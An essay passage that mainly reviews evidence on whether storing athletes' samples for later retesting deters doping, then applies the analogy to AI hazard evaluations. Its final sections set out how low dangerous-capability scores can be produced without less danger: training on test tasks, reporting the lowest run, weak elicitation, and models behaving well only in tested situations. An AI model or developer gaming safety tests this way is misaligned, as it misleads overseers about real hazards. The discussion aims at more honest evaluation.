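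For anti-doping, this would mean telling athletes that the agency stores samples and may use new methods, but not which samples or methods it will choose. Once the agency charged someone, it would disclose how the test works, how often it gives false positives and what the laboratory found. Independent scientists could check a secret method under a confidentiality agreement before anyone faced a charge. A method would stay secret only until its first contested case, but this matters little if the agency has already applied it to all the samples it wanted to retest, because athletes can't go back and change what they took.

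## What athletes say about stored samples and later tests

Anti-doping agencies already tell athletes that they store samples, but not much about how they use them. Sport Ireland (2025), which runs drug testing for Irish sport, tells athletes in a leaflet that it may store their sample for up to ten years and re-analyse it at any time. The passage on storage gives no figures for how many samples it keeps or how often it retests them. Sport Ireland also emails athletes when a test is negative, so someone who dopes and passes knows that they passed but has only a vague warning about later tests.

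To find out whether that warning works, researchers have mostly asked athletes, sometimes about themselves and sometimes about an invented colleague.

### How much less a later test counts

Huybers and Mazanov (2012), in *What would Kim do*, first held focus groups with athletes and coaches to learn what matters in a decision to dope. They then told athletes about Kim, an invented colleague who is thinking of using a banned drug, and showed them eight pairs of situations. For each pair, the athletes chose the situation in which Kim was more likely to take the drug.

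Every situation combined several details:

- **Motive:** what the drug would do for Kim's results, how much money was at stake and what the money depended on.
- **The drug:** who encouraged Kim to take it, where the information about it came from and what it might do to Kim's health.
- **Deterrence:** the chance of detection at the event, the chance of detection in the future, and the chance of prosecution, either from a test or from other evidence.
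- **Consequences:** what Kim would lose if prosecuted, in money and otherwise.

Athletes who rate threats one at a time can call all of them important. Here they had to make trade-offs, for instance between a large prize with a high chance of later detection and a small prize with a low chance. A statistical model fitted to many such choices can estimate how strongly each detail affects them. The estimates are relative, so they show which threat matters more to athletes but not how many athletes would dope.

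Westmattelmann, Dreiskämper and colleagues (2018), in *Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime*, write that the prospect of a later test on a stored sample deterred athletes only half as much as the risk of being caught soon after giving the sample. They call this surprising, given how many athletes Olympic retests had caught. Discounting could explain it, since someone who discounts future penalties at 10% a year gives a penalty seven years away about half the weight of an immediate one. But athletes may also have doubted that anyone would retest Kim's sample, whatever the description said.

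*Effects of Situational Costs and Benefits on Projected Doping Likelihood* (2018), by Ring, Kavussanu and colleagues, including Mazanov, reused much of this material in a simpler form. The researchers asked 210 British athletes about Jo, an invented athlete who plays the respondent's sport at the same level and is seriously considering taking a banned drug before an important event. The athletes read 23 situations, each describing a single factor, and rated how likely Jo was to dope from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (very likely). The table shows the average ratings for the three threats that had both a weak and a strong version.

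| Threat | Low chance | High chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection on the day of the event | 4.48 | 1.36 | 3.12 |
| Detection in future from stored samples | 3.93 | 1.55 | 2.38 |
| A ban after a positive test | 4.04 | 1.41 | 2.63 |

Raising the chance of later detection from low to high lowered the rating about three-quarters as much as raising the chance of detection on the day. A high chance of a positive retest also seemed to put athletes off more than a £2,500 fine (1.94) or public humiliation in the media (1.69), but less than a £75,000 fine (1.36) or an increased risk of death (1.24).

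The gap between three-quarters and half may come partly from the scale. Ratings of 1.36 and 1.55 are both close to the lowest possible answer, which leaves little room to distinguish a strong threat from a slightly weaker one. Forced choices don't have that problem. The athletes also differed. Ring and colleagues describe Huybers and Mazanov's study as one of elite athletes, whereas 86% of their own respondents had never competed above county or regional level. The older, lower figure is therefore probably the better guide for elite sport.

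Either figure would be good news for agencies if athletes believed that a retest was likely to catch them. But Ring and colleagues told respondents that the chance was high. Their result measures how athletes think a fellow athlete tempted to dope would react to a convincing threat. It does not show whether real storage programmes convince athletes that they would probably be caught.

### Moderately or highly effective

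The survey by Westmattelmann and colleagues comes closer to real programmes because it covered measures that German athletes are subject to. The respondents were 42 male professional cyclists and 104 track and field athletes from the national squad, 44 of them women. They rated anti-doping measures from 1 (not effective) to 5 (very effective), the cyclists in spring 2015 and the track and field athletes a year later.

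| Measure | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Improved diagnostics | 4.29 |
| Longer bans | 4.01 |
| An anti-doping law | 3.75 |
| More follow-up controls | 3.73 |
| Indirect detection, such as the biological passport | 3.71 |
| More frequent testing | 3.63 |
| Education programme | 3.56 |
| Higher fines | 3.25 |

Follow-up controls, meaning retests of stored samples, ranked fourth among the twelve measures that both groups rated, but the ratings for the four measures from the anti-doping law to more frequent testing are so close that their order means little. Cyclists rated follow-up controls at 3.86 and track and field athletes at 3.67, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

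Two later articles describe athletes' opinion of retesting differently, although Westmattelmann is an author of both. *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* cites these 146 athletes and reports that they see it as "only a moderately effective" measure. Lanfer and colleagues write that athletes perceive it as "highly effective". The ratings support "moderately". The average of 3.73 lies between the middle of the scale and the second-highest answer, and with this many respondents the margin of error puts it between about 3.5 and 3.9. The original survey article also uses "moderately effective" for more frequent testing, which averaged 3.63. Improved diagnostics comes closest to deserving "highly effective".

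Athletes thus seem to value better tests more than stored samples, though those who rate one highly probably rate the other highly too. The statistical analysis that grouped the measures suggests this, because improved diagnostics and follow-up controls had a similar pattern. Westmattelmann and colleagues also cite an earlier survey, from 2002, in which German athletes wanted improved detection methods and more information about health risks, followed by more frequent testing, and did not support harsher punishment.

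The question has two weaknesses as a measure of deterrence. It was about *more* follow-up controls, so an athlete who feared retests but thought agencies already did enough of them could give a low rating. "Effective" could also mean either that retests catch dopers or that they deter them. An athlete could reasonably give a 5 because retests had exposed so many Olympic medallists, even though the threat of retests had not deterred those medallists.

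### Selection, detection and the ban

Overbye (2017), in *Deterrence by risk of detection*, asked 645 elite Danish athletes about the two steps of detection in ordinary testing, being selected for a test and then testing positive. 75% said the likelihood that a test would be positive was a deterrent, but only 40% said this of the risk of being selected. Athletes who were tested often, or whose sport had a high risk of doping, were more likely to see testing as a deterrent.

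Overbye also reports that 24% regarded neither of these as a deterrent, so 76% regarded at least one as a deterrent. Almost everyone who feared selection must also have feared a positive result, and about 36% of all the athletes feared a positive result but not selection. If that 36% think about storage the same way, better tests will do little to worry them, because they don't expect anyone to choose their sample. An agency would do better to convince them that it retests many stored samples.

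It is unclear how likely a retest would have to seem to deter athletes. Lauritzen and Solheim cite an estimate that a sanction becomes a credible threat only when people think it is at least 30% likely. No single threshold can be right for everyone, since athletes differ so much in what they stand to gain. But the estimate suggests that surveys should ask athletes to state the likelihood as a percentage, which would be more useful than another set of ratings.

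American athletes put punishment well ahead of detection as a deterrent. In its *2022 Athlete Perceptions Survey*, the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) asked what kind of measure would most effectively deter "you" from intentional doping. Sanctions got 64% of the answers, and the risk of detection and anti-doping education got 18% each. The agency invited 2,918 athletes, and 994 from 76 sports took part.

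This doesn't necessarily contradict the criminologists' finding that certainty deters more than severity, because the question made athletes choose between two things that only work together. An athlete who picks "sanctions" is probably imagining being caught and thinking about what would hurt, so an agency can't use that answer to decide whether to spend its next dollar on longer bans or better tests.

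When USADA asked American athletes which sanction would most deter athletes in their sport, 63% chose a ban, 14% public disclosure of the positive test, 10% a $10,000 penalty and 10% the loss of medals. A ban means little to a retired athlete, so a retest after retirement would weaken the sanction that most athletes chose. It would still allow disclosure and the loss of medals, which together were the choice of about a quarter.

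Among detection measures, 41% of respondents thought unpredictable testing would deter most, and 21% chose more frequent tests. The other options were testing at more competitions, testing more athletes at each competition, making more athletes subject to testing, and reports of where athletes can be found. The survey did not include retesting as an option, so it provides no direct evidence about it.

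It does show that many athletes have reason to expect better tests to matter. Some 53% thought the science of testing was behind athletes' ability to dodge it, and 32% thought the two were level. But 78% would prefer a test that misses some dopers to one that catches every doper but accuses some innocent athletes, so athletes who accept storage in principle may still worry about what a more sensitive test will find. However, USADA reports that 94% trusted its procedures for keeping their samples safe.

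### Athletes who doped anyway

Few of the people in these surveys are likely to have doped and been punished for it. Kirby and colleagues (2011) interviewed elite athletes who had admitted doping, and Engelberg and colleagues (2015) interviewed athletes who had committed doping violations. According to Westmattelmann and colleagues, both studies found that athletes did not see the detection efforts in their sport as a credible threat. *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* reports that athletes in these studies named feelings such as guilt and shame as the main deterrents, ahead of testing and sanctions. They also said that doping tends to start early in a career and that some sporting cultures treat it as normal.

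These interviews are valuable because the speakers had faced the decision whether to dope. But the researchers could only find people whom the threat of testing had failed to deter. An athlete who considered doping, thought about the laboratory and decided against it would never appear in such a study. The interviews therefore explain how deterrence fails without showing how often it does. The interviewees had also doped before the 2015 Code extended sample storage to ten years, so their opinions of testing are mostly about the initial test.

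If guilt and shame are what hold athletes back, a retest might still add something, because it could expose a secret long after the athlete has built a public life on it. *To dope or not to dope* (Overbye, Knudsen and Pfister, 2013) reports on 645 elite athletes, with an average age of 22, who imagined having to decide whether to dope. Legal and social sanctions were among the strongest deterrents. A 22-year-old who gives a sample today could face exposure at 32, perhaps as a coach or a parent, but may not think that far ahead.

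Athletes who stay clean tend to explain it by their values. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Thrower, Martinelli and colleagues, 2023), British track and field athletes said in interviews that they competed clean because of how they had been raised, not from fear of sanctions. The paper's review of earlier research makes the stronger claim that athletes consider testing and sanctions ineffective at preventing doping, but two of the surveys it cites for this don't support such a broad claim. In Overbye's survey, three-quarters of athletes called the likelihood of a positive result a deterrent, and in the German survey, athletes rated better diagnostics and longer bans above education.

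### Medals that arrive years late

Thrower and colleagues re-analysed 13 focus groups with 82 elite athletes from Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Slovenia and the United Kingdom, all of whom described themselves as clean. One theme was the harm of having to compete alongside dopers. In earlier interviews that they review, athletes described missing out on qualification, medals and sponsorship, and habitually wondering whether an opponent was doping instead of concentrating on their own performance.

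*The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* draws on this research when it discusses "lost moments". Athletes point out that a medal ceremony and the attention that follows a big win cannot be fully restored years later, and that any financial compensation is usually too small. Dopers keep part of what they gained even if a later test catches them. But these complaints come from athletes who lost medals to dopers, so their disappointment doesn't show how much dopers worry about being disqualified later.

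### The same warning from very different programmes

Athletes' beliefs about retesting may have little to do with what their own agency does. Lanfer and colleagues found that practice varies between agencies, including their reasons for storing samples and for retrieving them to retest. Since 2021, international rules have required anti-doping organisations to have a written strategy for storing and retesting samples. Thrower and colleagues add that the International Testing Agency has set up a central facility that can store samples taken in the run-up to an Olympics for up to ten years, at no extra cost to national agencies and federations. These changes make storage easier, but an agency can still retest almost none of its samples.

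Suppose one agency retests 30% of its samples and another 1%, and both tell athletes only that they may re-analyse samples for ten years. In the earlier example of a retest after seven years, an athlete's true expected loss is about 62 under the first agency and 2 under the second. If athletes rely on the warning, they will form much the same belief about their risk under either agency. The second agency then benefits from the reputation the first builds by retesting more, while the first gets no additional deterrence from doing so.

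The first agency could claim the credit by publishing how many samples it had retested. *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* similarly recommends telling athletes about storage times, retesting procedures and advances in detection. An agency could publish totals without revealing whose samples it chose. Publishing accurate totals would weaken the second agency's threat.

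### Whose fear the surveys measure

Most athletes in each of these studies presumably don't dope or want to, so average ratings mainly reflect people who don't need deterring. If 15% of athletes were tempted and storage stopped a third of them, the policy would be a large success. But in a survey of 146 people, that would be about seven athletes, and their answers would hardly change the average.

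Asking about Kim or Jo avoids some of this problem, since the scenario says that the invented athlete is tempted. The method assumes that respondents reveal what they would do themselves when they say what Jo would do, because people tend to think others are like them (the false-consensus effect). Ring and colleagues' data only partly support this. In situations that favoured doping, athletes who cared more about being a moral person gave almost the same ratings for Jo as those who cared less (a correlation of −0.04). Athletes who were readier to excuse doping did think Jo was more likely to dope (a correlation of 0.32). The answers seem to reflect both the respondents' own attitudes and their beliefs about other people.

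In the American survey, athletes thought that 10% of elite US athletes in their own sport were doping, but that 32% of foreign athletes in other sports were. Someone who thinks other athletes cheat may also think they are harder to deter.

Questions about oneself have the opposite problem. Ring (2020), in *The self other divergence effect*, notes that the answers are open to bias. Athletes have particular reason to be cautious when the agency that tests them also sends the questionnaire, as USADA did. The German sports federations sent out the invitations for Westmattelmann's survey. Both surveys were voluntary, and about two-thirds of the athletes didn't answer the American one.

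Convenience may also affect the ratings. The German athletes gave their lowest score, 2.73, to increased use of the online system in which they have to report their whereabouts, and Westmattelmann and colleagues suspect that the time it takes is one reason. Retesting takes none of a clean athlete's time, which may explain some of its respectable score.

### A question about a test that does not exist

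Even a frank answer about stored samples would not show exactly what the athlete feared. A laboratory may retest a sample because a new method has become available, because it has received a tip, or because an existing method was too expensive to use on everyone. Only the first reason involves a test that did not exist when the athlete doped. Researchers could separate the fear of new methods from the other fears by randomly giving each athlete one of four versions of a story. In every version, an athlete in the respondent's sport and at the same level can get a drug that today's routine tests miss, and has to give a sample tomorrow.

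- **Version 1:** The laboratory will destroy the sample after three months, without any further tests.
- **Version 2:** The laboratory has a test that always finds the drug but is too expensive for routine use. In five years it will run this test on one in five stored samples, picked at random.
- **Version 3:** No test for the drug exists. Specialists put the chance that someone will invent one, and that it will expose this sample in five years' time, at one in five.
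- **Version 4:** No test for the drug exists. Someone may invent one, and it may expose this sample in five years' time.

The respondents would then say whether the athlete takes the drug. The difference between versions 1 and 2 would measure the effect of delaying detection when the test already exists. Versions 2 and 3 have the same odds, penalty and delay, so any difference between them would come from the test not having been invented yet. Version 4 adds ambiguity by leaving out the odds. Researchers would also have to ask those respondents to estimate the odds themselves, because an athlete who puts the chance of being caught at 2% and ignores the threat is not reacting to ambiguity.

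Such a study would need about 1,100 respondents for each version, more than answered the whole American survey, to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 25% in the share who expect the athlete to dope. To detect a difference between 20% and 30%, it would need about 290 per version. Showing each athlete several pairs of stories, as Huybers and Mazanov did, would reduce these numbers, but athletes who saw the versions side by side might guess what the researchers wanted to know.

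## What athletes and offenders did when later detection was possible

The IOC was already freezing every sample by the 2008 Beijing and 2012 London Games, so athletes from those Games who failed a later test had doped when a stored sample could still expose them. Kolliari-Turner, Lima and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Anti-Doping Rule Violations That Have Impacted Medal Results*, counted 142 athletes caught by Olympic retests: 5 from Athens, 65 from Beijing and 72 from London. Weightlifting and athletics accounted for 126 of them, and 90% of the samples contained traces of steroids.

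### Weightlifters who stopped in time

*Doping practices in international weightlifting* (Kolliari-Turner, Oliver and colleagues, 2021) looks more closely at the 61 weightlifters caught by retests of samples from Beijing and London. They were about one in eight of the 515 weightlifters who competed at those two Games, and 34 of the 61 had won medals. In 58 cases, the laboratory found stanozolol or dehydrochloromethyltestosterone, a steroid better known as Oral-Turinabol.

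These lifters appear to have used steroids in training and stopped early enough that their urine no longer contained the metabolites laboratories then looked for. They passed their tests at the time. Chemists later found longer-lasting metabolites, which doubled the detection window for some steroids, and the lifters' stored samples tested positive.

Nobody asked the lifters about their doping schedules, so the timing is inferred from a negative first test and a positive retest. Retests also catch only people who passed the first test, which makes dopers look more careful than they are on average. But careless dopers seem to have been rare. Wassong's (2026) history of the IOC's anti-doping policy, *Institutionelle Entwicklungslinien der Anti-Doping-Politik des Internationalen Olympischen Komitees*, lists only six positive tests at the time of the Beijing Games and seven at the time of the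 London Games.

The known test therefore made lifters stop taking steroids in the last weeks before a competition, but the possibility of a better test later was not enough to make these 61 stop altogether.

A third steroid supports this reading. Metandienone was among the three steroids that laboratories found most often in weightlifters between 2008 and 2019. But the other two accounted for 83% of what the retests found, so metandienone can have made up only a small part. This is probably because the Cologne laboratory had reported metandienone's long-lasting metabolite in 2006. Lifters who took the drug too close to the Games risked failing the first test, and those who knew this could stop earlier or use something else.

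Retests can't show how many athletes storage deterred, because they reveal only athletes who doped anyway. If storage had persuaded another 60 lifters to stay clean, the list of violations would be the same. The number of retrospective cases therefore doesn't establish that storage fails to deter, as some authors cited by Kolliari-Turner and colleagues argue.

Every Romanian and Moldovan weightlifter who competed in London later had a violation, so the threat of later detection cannot have kept anyone on those two teams clean. On teams where some lifters passed both the original test and the retest, we can't tell whether the threat deterred those lifters, they would have stayed clean anyway, or they hid their doping better.

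### What they could have known

Kolliari-Turner and colleagues write that athletes had known since 2004 that retesting was possible. They cite no survey of athletes, and a 20-year-old lifter may not have heard of the policy even though it was public. A team doctor or coach who planned the doping would be more likely to know.

Even athletes who knew that their samples were being stored had little reason to think that this threatened steroid users. At the time of the Beijing Games, no Olympic samples had ever been retested. The first retest, six months later, caught six athletes, including two medallists, but it covered only CERA, an endurance drug. The IOC began its first targeted retests of urine in 2012, with the samples from Athens. A lifter preparing for London could reasonably have thought that retests were a problem for cyclists and distance runners.

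Some weightlifters may also have come to expect protection from officials. An independent investigation found that the president of the international federation, Tamás Aján, had disclosed the confidential dates of planned tests, and that the federation had delayed telling 18 Azerbaijani lifters about their violations, so they could go on winning medals in 2013. Athletes whose officials had always protected them may not have considered that the federation did not control the samples stored by the IOC.

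Kolliari-Turner and colleagues found that when a retest affected a medal, the violation became public an average of 6.8 years after the Games, close to the seven-year delay in the earlier worked example. Athletes at the next Games therefore usually had to decide whether to dope before they could learn who had been caught by retests from the previous one.

### From 73 cases to eleven

Athletes who went to Rio in 2016 had more warning that their samples could be retested later. By March of that year, the IOC had announced that it was retesting hundreds of samples from Beijing and London. If the threat of retesting deters athletes once they take it seriously, there should have been less doping in Rio.

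At first sight, re-analysis found fewer cases from the Rio Games than from London. The International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* reports 73 violations from London. The agency launched the Rio programme in December 2023 and announced a positive test from a track cyclist in March 2024, then two more cases that July. Seven others followed in January 2026, when the International Testing Agency (2026) said the total was ten and the programme was close to completion. These seven included a bronze medallist in weightlifting and a sprinter who had reached the 200 metres final, according to the Associated Press' *Medalist among 7 athletes caught doping in fresh tests*. In March 2026 the agency announced an eleventh positive test, from a weightlifter who had finished fifth.

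| Games | Samples taken | Samples retested | Positive retests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 2008 | 4,800 | 1,053 | 54 |
| London 2012 | 5,000 | 2,727 | 73 |
| Rio 2016 | 4,882 | Not available in May 2026 | 11 by March 2026 |

Wassong gives these figures, except for the eleventh Rio case. The Beijing total is lower than the 65 athletes in the medal study, perhaps partly because it leaves out the earlier retests for CERA.

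Whether the violation rate fell from London to Rio depends on how many Rio samples the agency retested, and that number is missing. In London, 2.7% of retested samples led to a violation. If the agency retested 2,727 samples from Rio too, eleven positives would be 0.4%, a fall of 85%. If it retested only about 410, the rate would be the same as in London.

Falling numbers of positive tests have misled people before. Wassong recounts that in 2013 the official count was 23 positive tests for Athens, 14 for Beijing and 11 for London, and that the decline served as public evidence that doping was under control. At that time, most of the Beijing and London cases had not yet been detected in the stored samples.

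### A smaller gap between tests

A retest finds only what the first test missed, so the number of positive retests depends on how much testing has improved since the first test. Most of the London cases came from a test for long-lasting steroid metabolites that did not exist in 2012. ITA notes that the Rio laboratory already had this test when it first analysed samples in 2016.

Suppose that 4% of samples at both the London and Rio Games came from athletes who had recently used steroids. Suppose also that the first test in London missed nearly all of these samples and a later test found 60% of them, so 2.4% of retests were positive. If the first test in Rio already found 60% and a better test years later found 70%, the retests would newly detect only 10% of the steroid users' samples, or 0.4% of all samples. Positive retests would then have fallen by five-sixths even though athletes' behaviour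 had not changed.

However, this explanation implies that if athletes in Rio had doped as athletes did in London, the new test should have caught most of them at the Games. In the example, that would have meant about 117 positive tests in August 2016, but Wassong lists six. The combined total from first tests and retests fell from 80 for London to 17 for Rio, and a smaller gap between the tests can't account for that on its own.

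Something else must have changed, and the most obvious explanation is that athletes had learned about the new test. They could stop taking steroids earlier or switch to drugs that leave the body faster, which *Doping practices in international weightlifting* predicts as a response to longer detection windows. That would be a reaction to a known test, like the washout periods before London, and would not show whether athletes feared unknown ones.

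Many of the athletes most likely to dope were also absent from the 2016 Games in Rio. One stated aim of the retests early that year was to keep out athletes who had cheated in Beijing or London. Russia accounted for 21 of the 73 London cases, and its weightlifters and almost all of its track and field athletes were barred from Rio. Retesting may therefore have reduced doping in Rio by keeping dopers out, even if it did not deter anyone.

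The Rio laboratory may also have missed things that the new test could have found. One of the retest cases involved Oral-Turinabol, one of the two main steroids in the London retests. The International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges CAS ADD decision disqualifying results of wrestler Soslan Daurov* reports that the athlete gave the sample on 12 August 2016 and that the Court of Arbitration for Sport confirmed the violation in September 2026. He finished 15th. But the agency attributes most of the seven cases it announced in January 2026 mainly to newer methods and greater sensitivity, not to mistakes in 2016.

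Finally, the testing programme in Rio was poor. *Aux Jeux de Rio, la grande passoire des contrôles antidopage* (Bouchez and Guillou, 2016) summarises a report by independent observers. A few days before the opening ceremony, 4,125 of the athletes entered for the Games, more than a third, had not given a sample that year, and 1,913 of them competed in the ten sports with the highest risk of doping. Officials were supposed to test the first five in every event but did so only in the riskiest sports, and not always there. Weak testing before the Games would if anything have encouraged doping, and a doper who gave no sample at the Games can't later fail a retest.

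Fear of future tests may have contributed to the fall between London and Rio. But it is one of at least five explanations, and no one can estimate its share from the published figures.

### Whose samples came out of the freezer

The rate of positive retests also depends on which samples the agency chooses. For London, it selected them by risk, considering the sport, country, investigation results and sample condition. The selection was uneven across sports, as the agency's breakdown shows.

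| Sport | Samples available | Samples retested | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weightlifting | 138 | 135 | 36 |
| Athletics | 673 | 540 | 28 |
| Aquatics | 591 | 483 | 1 |
| Football | 277 | 74 | 0 |
| Sailing | 141 | 3 | 0 |
| All sports | 4,006 | 2,727 | 73 |

Weightlifting produced more than one violation for every four samples retested. Outside weightlifting and athletics, 2,052 retests led to only nine violations, a rate of 0.4%. Two programmes could therefore have very different rates because one included more weightlifters. The rate also tends to fall as a programme grows, if the agency starts with the samples it considers most suspicious. This may partly explain why the rate for London was about half the 5.1% found for Beijing, where the IOC retested about a fifth of the samples.

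Weightlifters at the 2012 London Olympics turned out to have a 98% chance of being retested, higher than in any of the worked examples so far. The IOC declined to publish a detailed retest plan on the grounds that unpredictability makes deterrence more effective. But announcing that it would retest nearly every weightlifter might well have deterred more of them from doping. Sailors, on the other hand, can now see that the agency retested three of their 141 samples.

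### Retests that found nothing

Some programmes have found no doping. Sport Integrity Australia's *No positive tests reported in the re-analysis of long-term storage samples* describes retests of 100 samples that potential Olympians and Paralympians gave between 2013 and 2016, all of which were negative. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if the true rate had been as high as in London, 100 samples would have had about a 7% chance of producing no positives.

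Cycling provides a larger and more puzzling case. In 2019, Austrian and German police exposed a blood-doping network run by a German doctor, Mark Schmidt, who admitted having doped athletes since 2012. The international cycling federation asked the foundation that ran its testing to reanalyse stored samples. L'Équipe's *Aucun positif dans les réanalyses de l'UCI* (2020) reports that the foundation carefully selected more than 800 blood and urine samples from 2013 to 2019 and that every retest was negative.

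The selected riders may have been clean, or the retests may have lacked a method that could find transfusions of an athlete's own blood, which are very hard to detect. In the second case, the doctor's clients would have been right, at least so far, not to worry that their stored samples would expose them.

No athlete tested positive at the 1980 Moscow Olympics. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues mention a later unofficial analysis suggesting that about 20% of the tested athletes had probably taken testosterone, for which no test existed at the time. They also mention reports that people had swapped urine samples.

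### Offenders whose DNA was on file

The better evidence on the effects of stored records comes from outside sport. Police in many countries keep the DNA profiles of people who have been charged or convicted. If one of them leaves blood, hair or saliva at a later crime scene, a computer can match it to the profile. Governments have expanded these databases on particular dates, so economists can compare people who were included with similar people who just missed being included.

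In *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime* (2017), the economist Jennifer Doleac used such expansions in American states to compare offenders released shortly before a state began collecting DNA for their type of offence with those released shortly after. Violent offenders whose profiles were on file were 17% less likely to be convicted of another crime within five years, and serious property offenders were 6% less likely.

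Offending probably fell by more than convictions did, because a DNA profile makes it easier to convict someone who reoffends. If being on file made a conviction 10% more likely for each crime, a 17% fall in convictions would mean about 25% fewer crimes. The number of positive doping tests likewise depends on both how many athletes dope and how likely they are to be caught. Here, though, convictions fell while the chance of being caught rose, so the profiled offenders must have committed fewer crimes.

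*The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders* (Anker, Doleac and Landersø, 2021) studied Denmark's large expansion of its DNA database in 2005. Adding an offender to the database reduced reoffending within the following year by up to 42%. The researchers also estimated how much it increased the police's chance of identifying those who did reoffend, and concluded that a 1% increase in the probability of detection reduced crime by more than 2%. Offenders in the database were also more likely to find work or enrol in education.

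These effects are large, and the study designs are far stronger than a comparison of two Olympic Games. The studies show that people with a criminal record can respond strongly to having their biological records stored. But applying the numbers to frozen urine would be a mistake, for two reasons.

The offenders knew that police could already match DNA, whereas an athlete with a stored sample has to worry about a test that may never be developed.

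Stored DNA profiles and stored urine samples also can expose different acts. A DNA profile makes every future crime riskier, so a person can avoid that risk by not offending again. A urine sample can expose only what was in the athlete's body when it was collected, and nothing the athlete does afterward reduces that risk. The threat of later testing therefore has to work before collection, on people who expect to give a sample soon.

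The closest equivalent in sport is the athlete biological passport, in which old records help expose later doping. The Danish and American results are therefore better evidence for the passport than for retesting. The criminal equivalent of retesting stored samples is analysing clothing and swabs that police collected decades earlier, before DNA profiling existed. This has solved old crimes, but hardly any of the offenders could have foreseen the method.

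### A study that could settle the matter

As a cheap first step, a laboratory could remove the effect of changing tests by taking random, anonymous samples from several Games, where they still exist, and analysing them all with the same modern method. The results would show whether steroid use before the Games really fell between London and Rio. The researchers would have to allow for decay in the older samples. They would also have to destroy the codes that link samples to athletes, to avoid a repeat of the Armstrong case. The comparison could not show whether any fall came from fear of future tests or from better timing against known ones.

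Measuring whether storage deters doping requires comparing athletes who face it with similar athletes who do not. Suppose that 40 sports programmes currently discard their samples after a few months. A lottery could decide which 20 begin ten-year storage now and which 20 begin three years later. All 40 would keep the same ordinary tests, and the early group would tell its athletes clearly what had changed. If doping fell from 15% to 11% in the early group and from 15% to 13% in the late group before the late group began storage, then storage would have reduced doping by two percentage points, since the late group's two-point drop happened without it.

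The lottery should cover whole programmes rather than individual athletes, because teammates talk to each other. The researchers should also ask athletes in both groups how likely they think a retest is. If storage did not reduce doping, the answers would show whether athletes had noticed the threat but disregarded it, or had never noticed it.

Researchers could complete such a study in a year or two rather than ten, because deterrence happens when an athlete decides whether to dope. Measuring it before any retests took place would also keep the resulting bans out of the comparison.

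The harder problem is to measure doping without relying on the retests themselves. There are three reasonable options, and a good study would use them all:

- **Anonymous surveys** can cover drugs that no test detects. Wassong cites one by the American discus thrower Jay Silvester, in which 68% of track and field athletes at the 1972 Munich Games had used steroids beforehand. The Games introduced steroid tests only four years later.
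- **Blood markers** would work for blood doping, as they have at athletics championships, but would miss most of what the weightlifters were taking.
- **Competition results** cost nothing to collect. *Performance Profiling* argues that top performances should get worse when a new test makes athletes give up an effective drug, just as they improved when steroids and EPO arrived. Better shoes or a talented generation could hide a small effect.

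A survey that asked athletes directly would need about 2,000 in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in doping from 15% to 12%. If it asked indirectly, with a third of respondents answering a harmless question instead, it would need about 5,600 in each group, or roughly as many in total as compete at a summer Olympics. Both numbers would be higher in practice because athletes in the same programme resemble each other. A smaller study could detect only a large effect, but the Danish offenders show that large effects are possible.

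A third group of programmes could isolate the effect of fearing tests that do not exist yet. They would store samples for just as long but promise to retest them only with today's methods. If their athletes doped as little as athletes whose samples could face any future method, fear of retesting would explain the deterrence, and the possibility of new tests would add nothing to it.

Sport has already tried something slightly similar, without a lottery. Researchers could compare programmes that sent many pre-Olympic samples to the International Testing Agency's central storage facility with programmes that sent few. But the scheme began with the Tokyo Games, just as the pandemic disrupted testing. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues report that Britain's agency carried out 126 tests from April to June 2020, down from 2,212 in the same months of 2019. Any change in doping that year could have come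 just as easily from the drop in testing as from the storage of samples, so a later Games would be a better starting point for the comparison.

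## What it means to optimize an AI model against a known hazard evaluation

Optimizing against a hazard evaluation means changing a model, or how it is tested, so that the result improves without a matching fall in the hazard, much as athletes time their drug use to a known test. This definition excludes improvements that come from reducing the hazard, because developers ought to respond to bad results. If a test shows that a model can help someone build a weapon and the developer removes that ability, the developer is not optimizing against the test.

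### Low scores are easy to produce

On most AI tests, developers want a high score, which is hard to fake. A model can't solve a hundred difficult maths problems unless it has the ability or has seen the answers. On a test of dangerous ability, developers hope for a low score, but a model that has the ability can easily get one. It may have had too little time, the wrong tools or confusing instructions, or it may have refused to try.

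A high score on such a test is therefore strong evidence of danger, but how much a low score shows depends on how hard the testers tried to get a high one. Other hazard evaluations measure behaviour, such as whether a model blackmails people when it has the chance. A low score on these may mean that the model generally behaves well, or only that it has learned to behave well in the situations the test uses.

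### Which changes count

Keeping dangerous material out of training is the clearest way to reduce a hazard, provided the model ends up less capable of dangerous tasks. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes another method, which confines knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses to parts of the model that can be switched off. A developer who uses either method successfully is not optimizing against an evaluation.

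Training on the test's own tasks, or on similar ones, is different. A model that has learned to refuse 200 particular questions about viruses may still answer another that is worded differently. The less the training changes the model's behavior outside the test, the more it counts as optimizing against the test.

Refusals in general are harder to classify. If people can reach a model only through the developer's service, reliable refusals reduce the hazard even though the ability remains. But a low score that depends on refusals means much less if anyone can download the model, because they can retrain it to stop refusing.

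A developer can also lower a score without further training, by choosing which version or result to report. Suppose ten versions of a model are equally dangerous, and each has a 30% chance of completing each of 100 hacking tasks. The lowest of the ten scores will average about 23% by chance, and with 27 versions the lowest will average about 21%. If some versions are more dangerous than others, the lowest scorer also tends to be a safer model, so only part of the improvement is luck.

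Finally, the developer can test with too little effort to show what the model can do. A model that succeeds at a task one time in five will score 20% with one attempt and 89% with ten. Developers have good reason to try hard on ordinary benchmarks. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the Chinese company Moonshot ran its new model at maximum reasoning effort for the benchmarks in its launch announcement. Developers should put at least as much effort into their hazard tests as into the benchmarks they advertise.

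| What the developer does | Score on the known test | Score on a new test that outsiders run |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the dangerous ability | Falls | Falls |
| Trains on the test's tasks or similar ones | Falls | Falls little or not at all |
| Reports the lowest of several results | Falls | Returns towards the average |
| Tests with little effort | Falls | Stays high if the outsiders try harder |

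### Checking with an independent test

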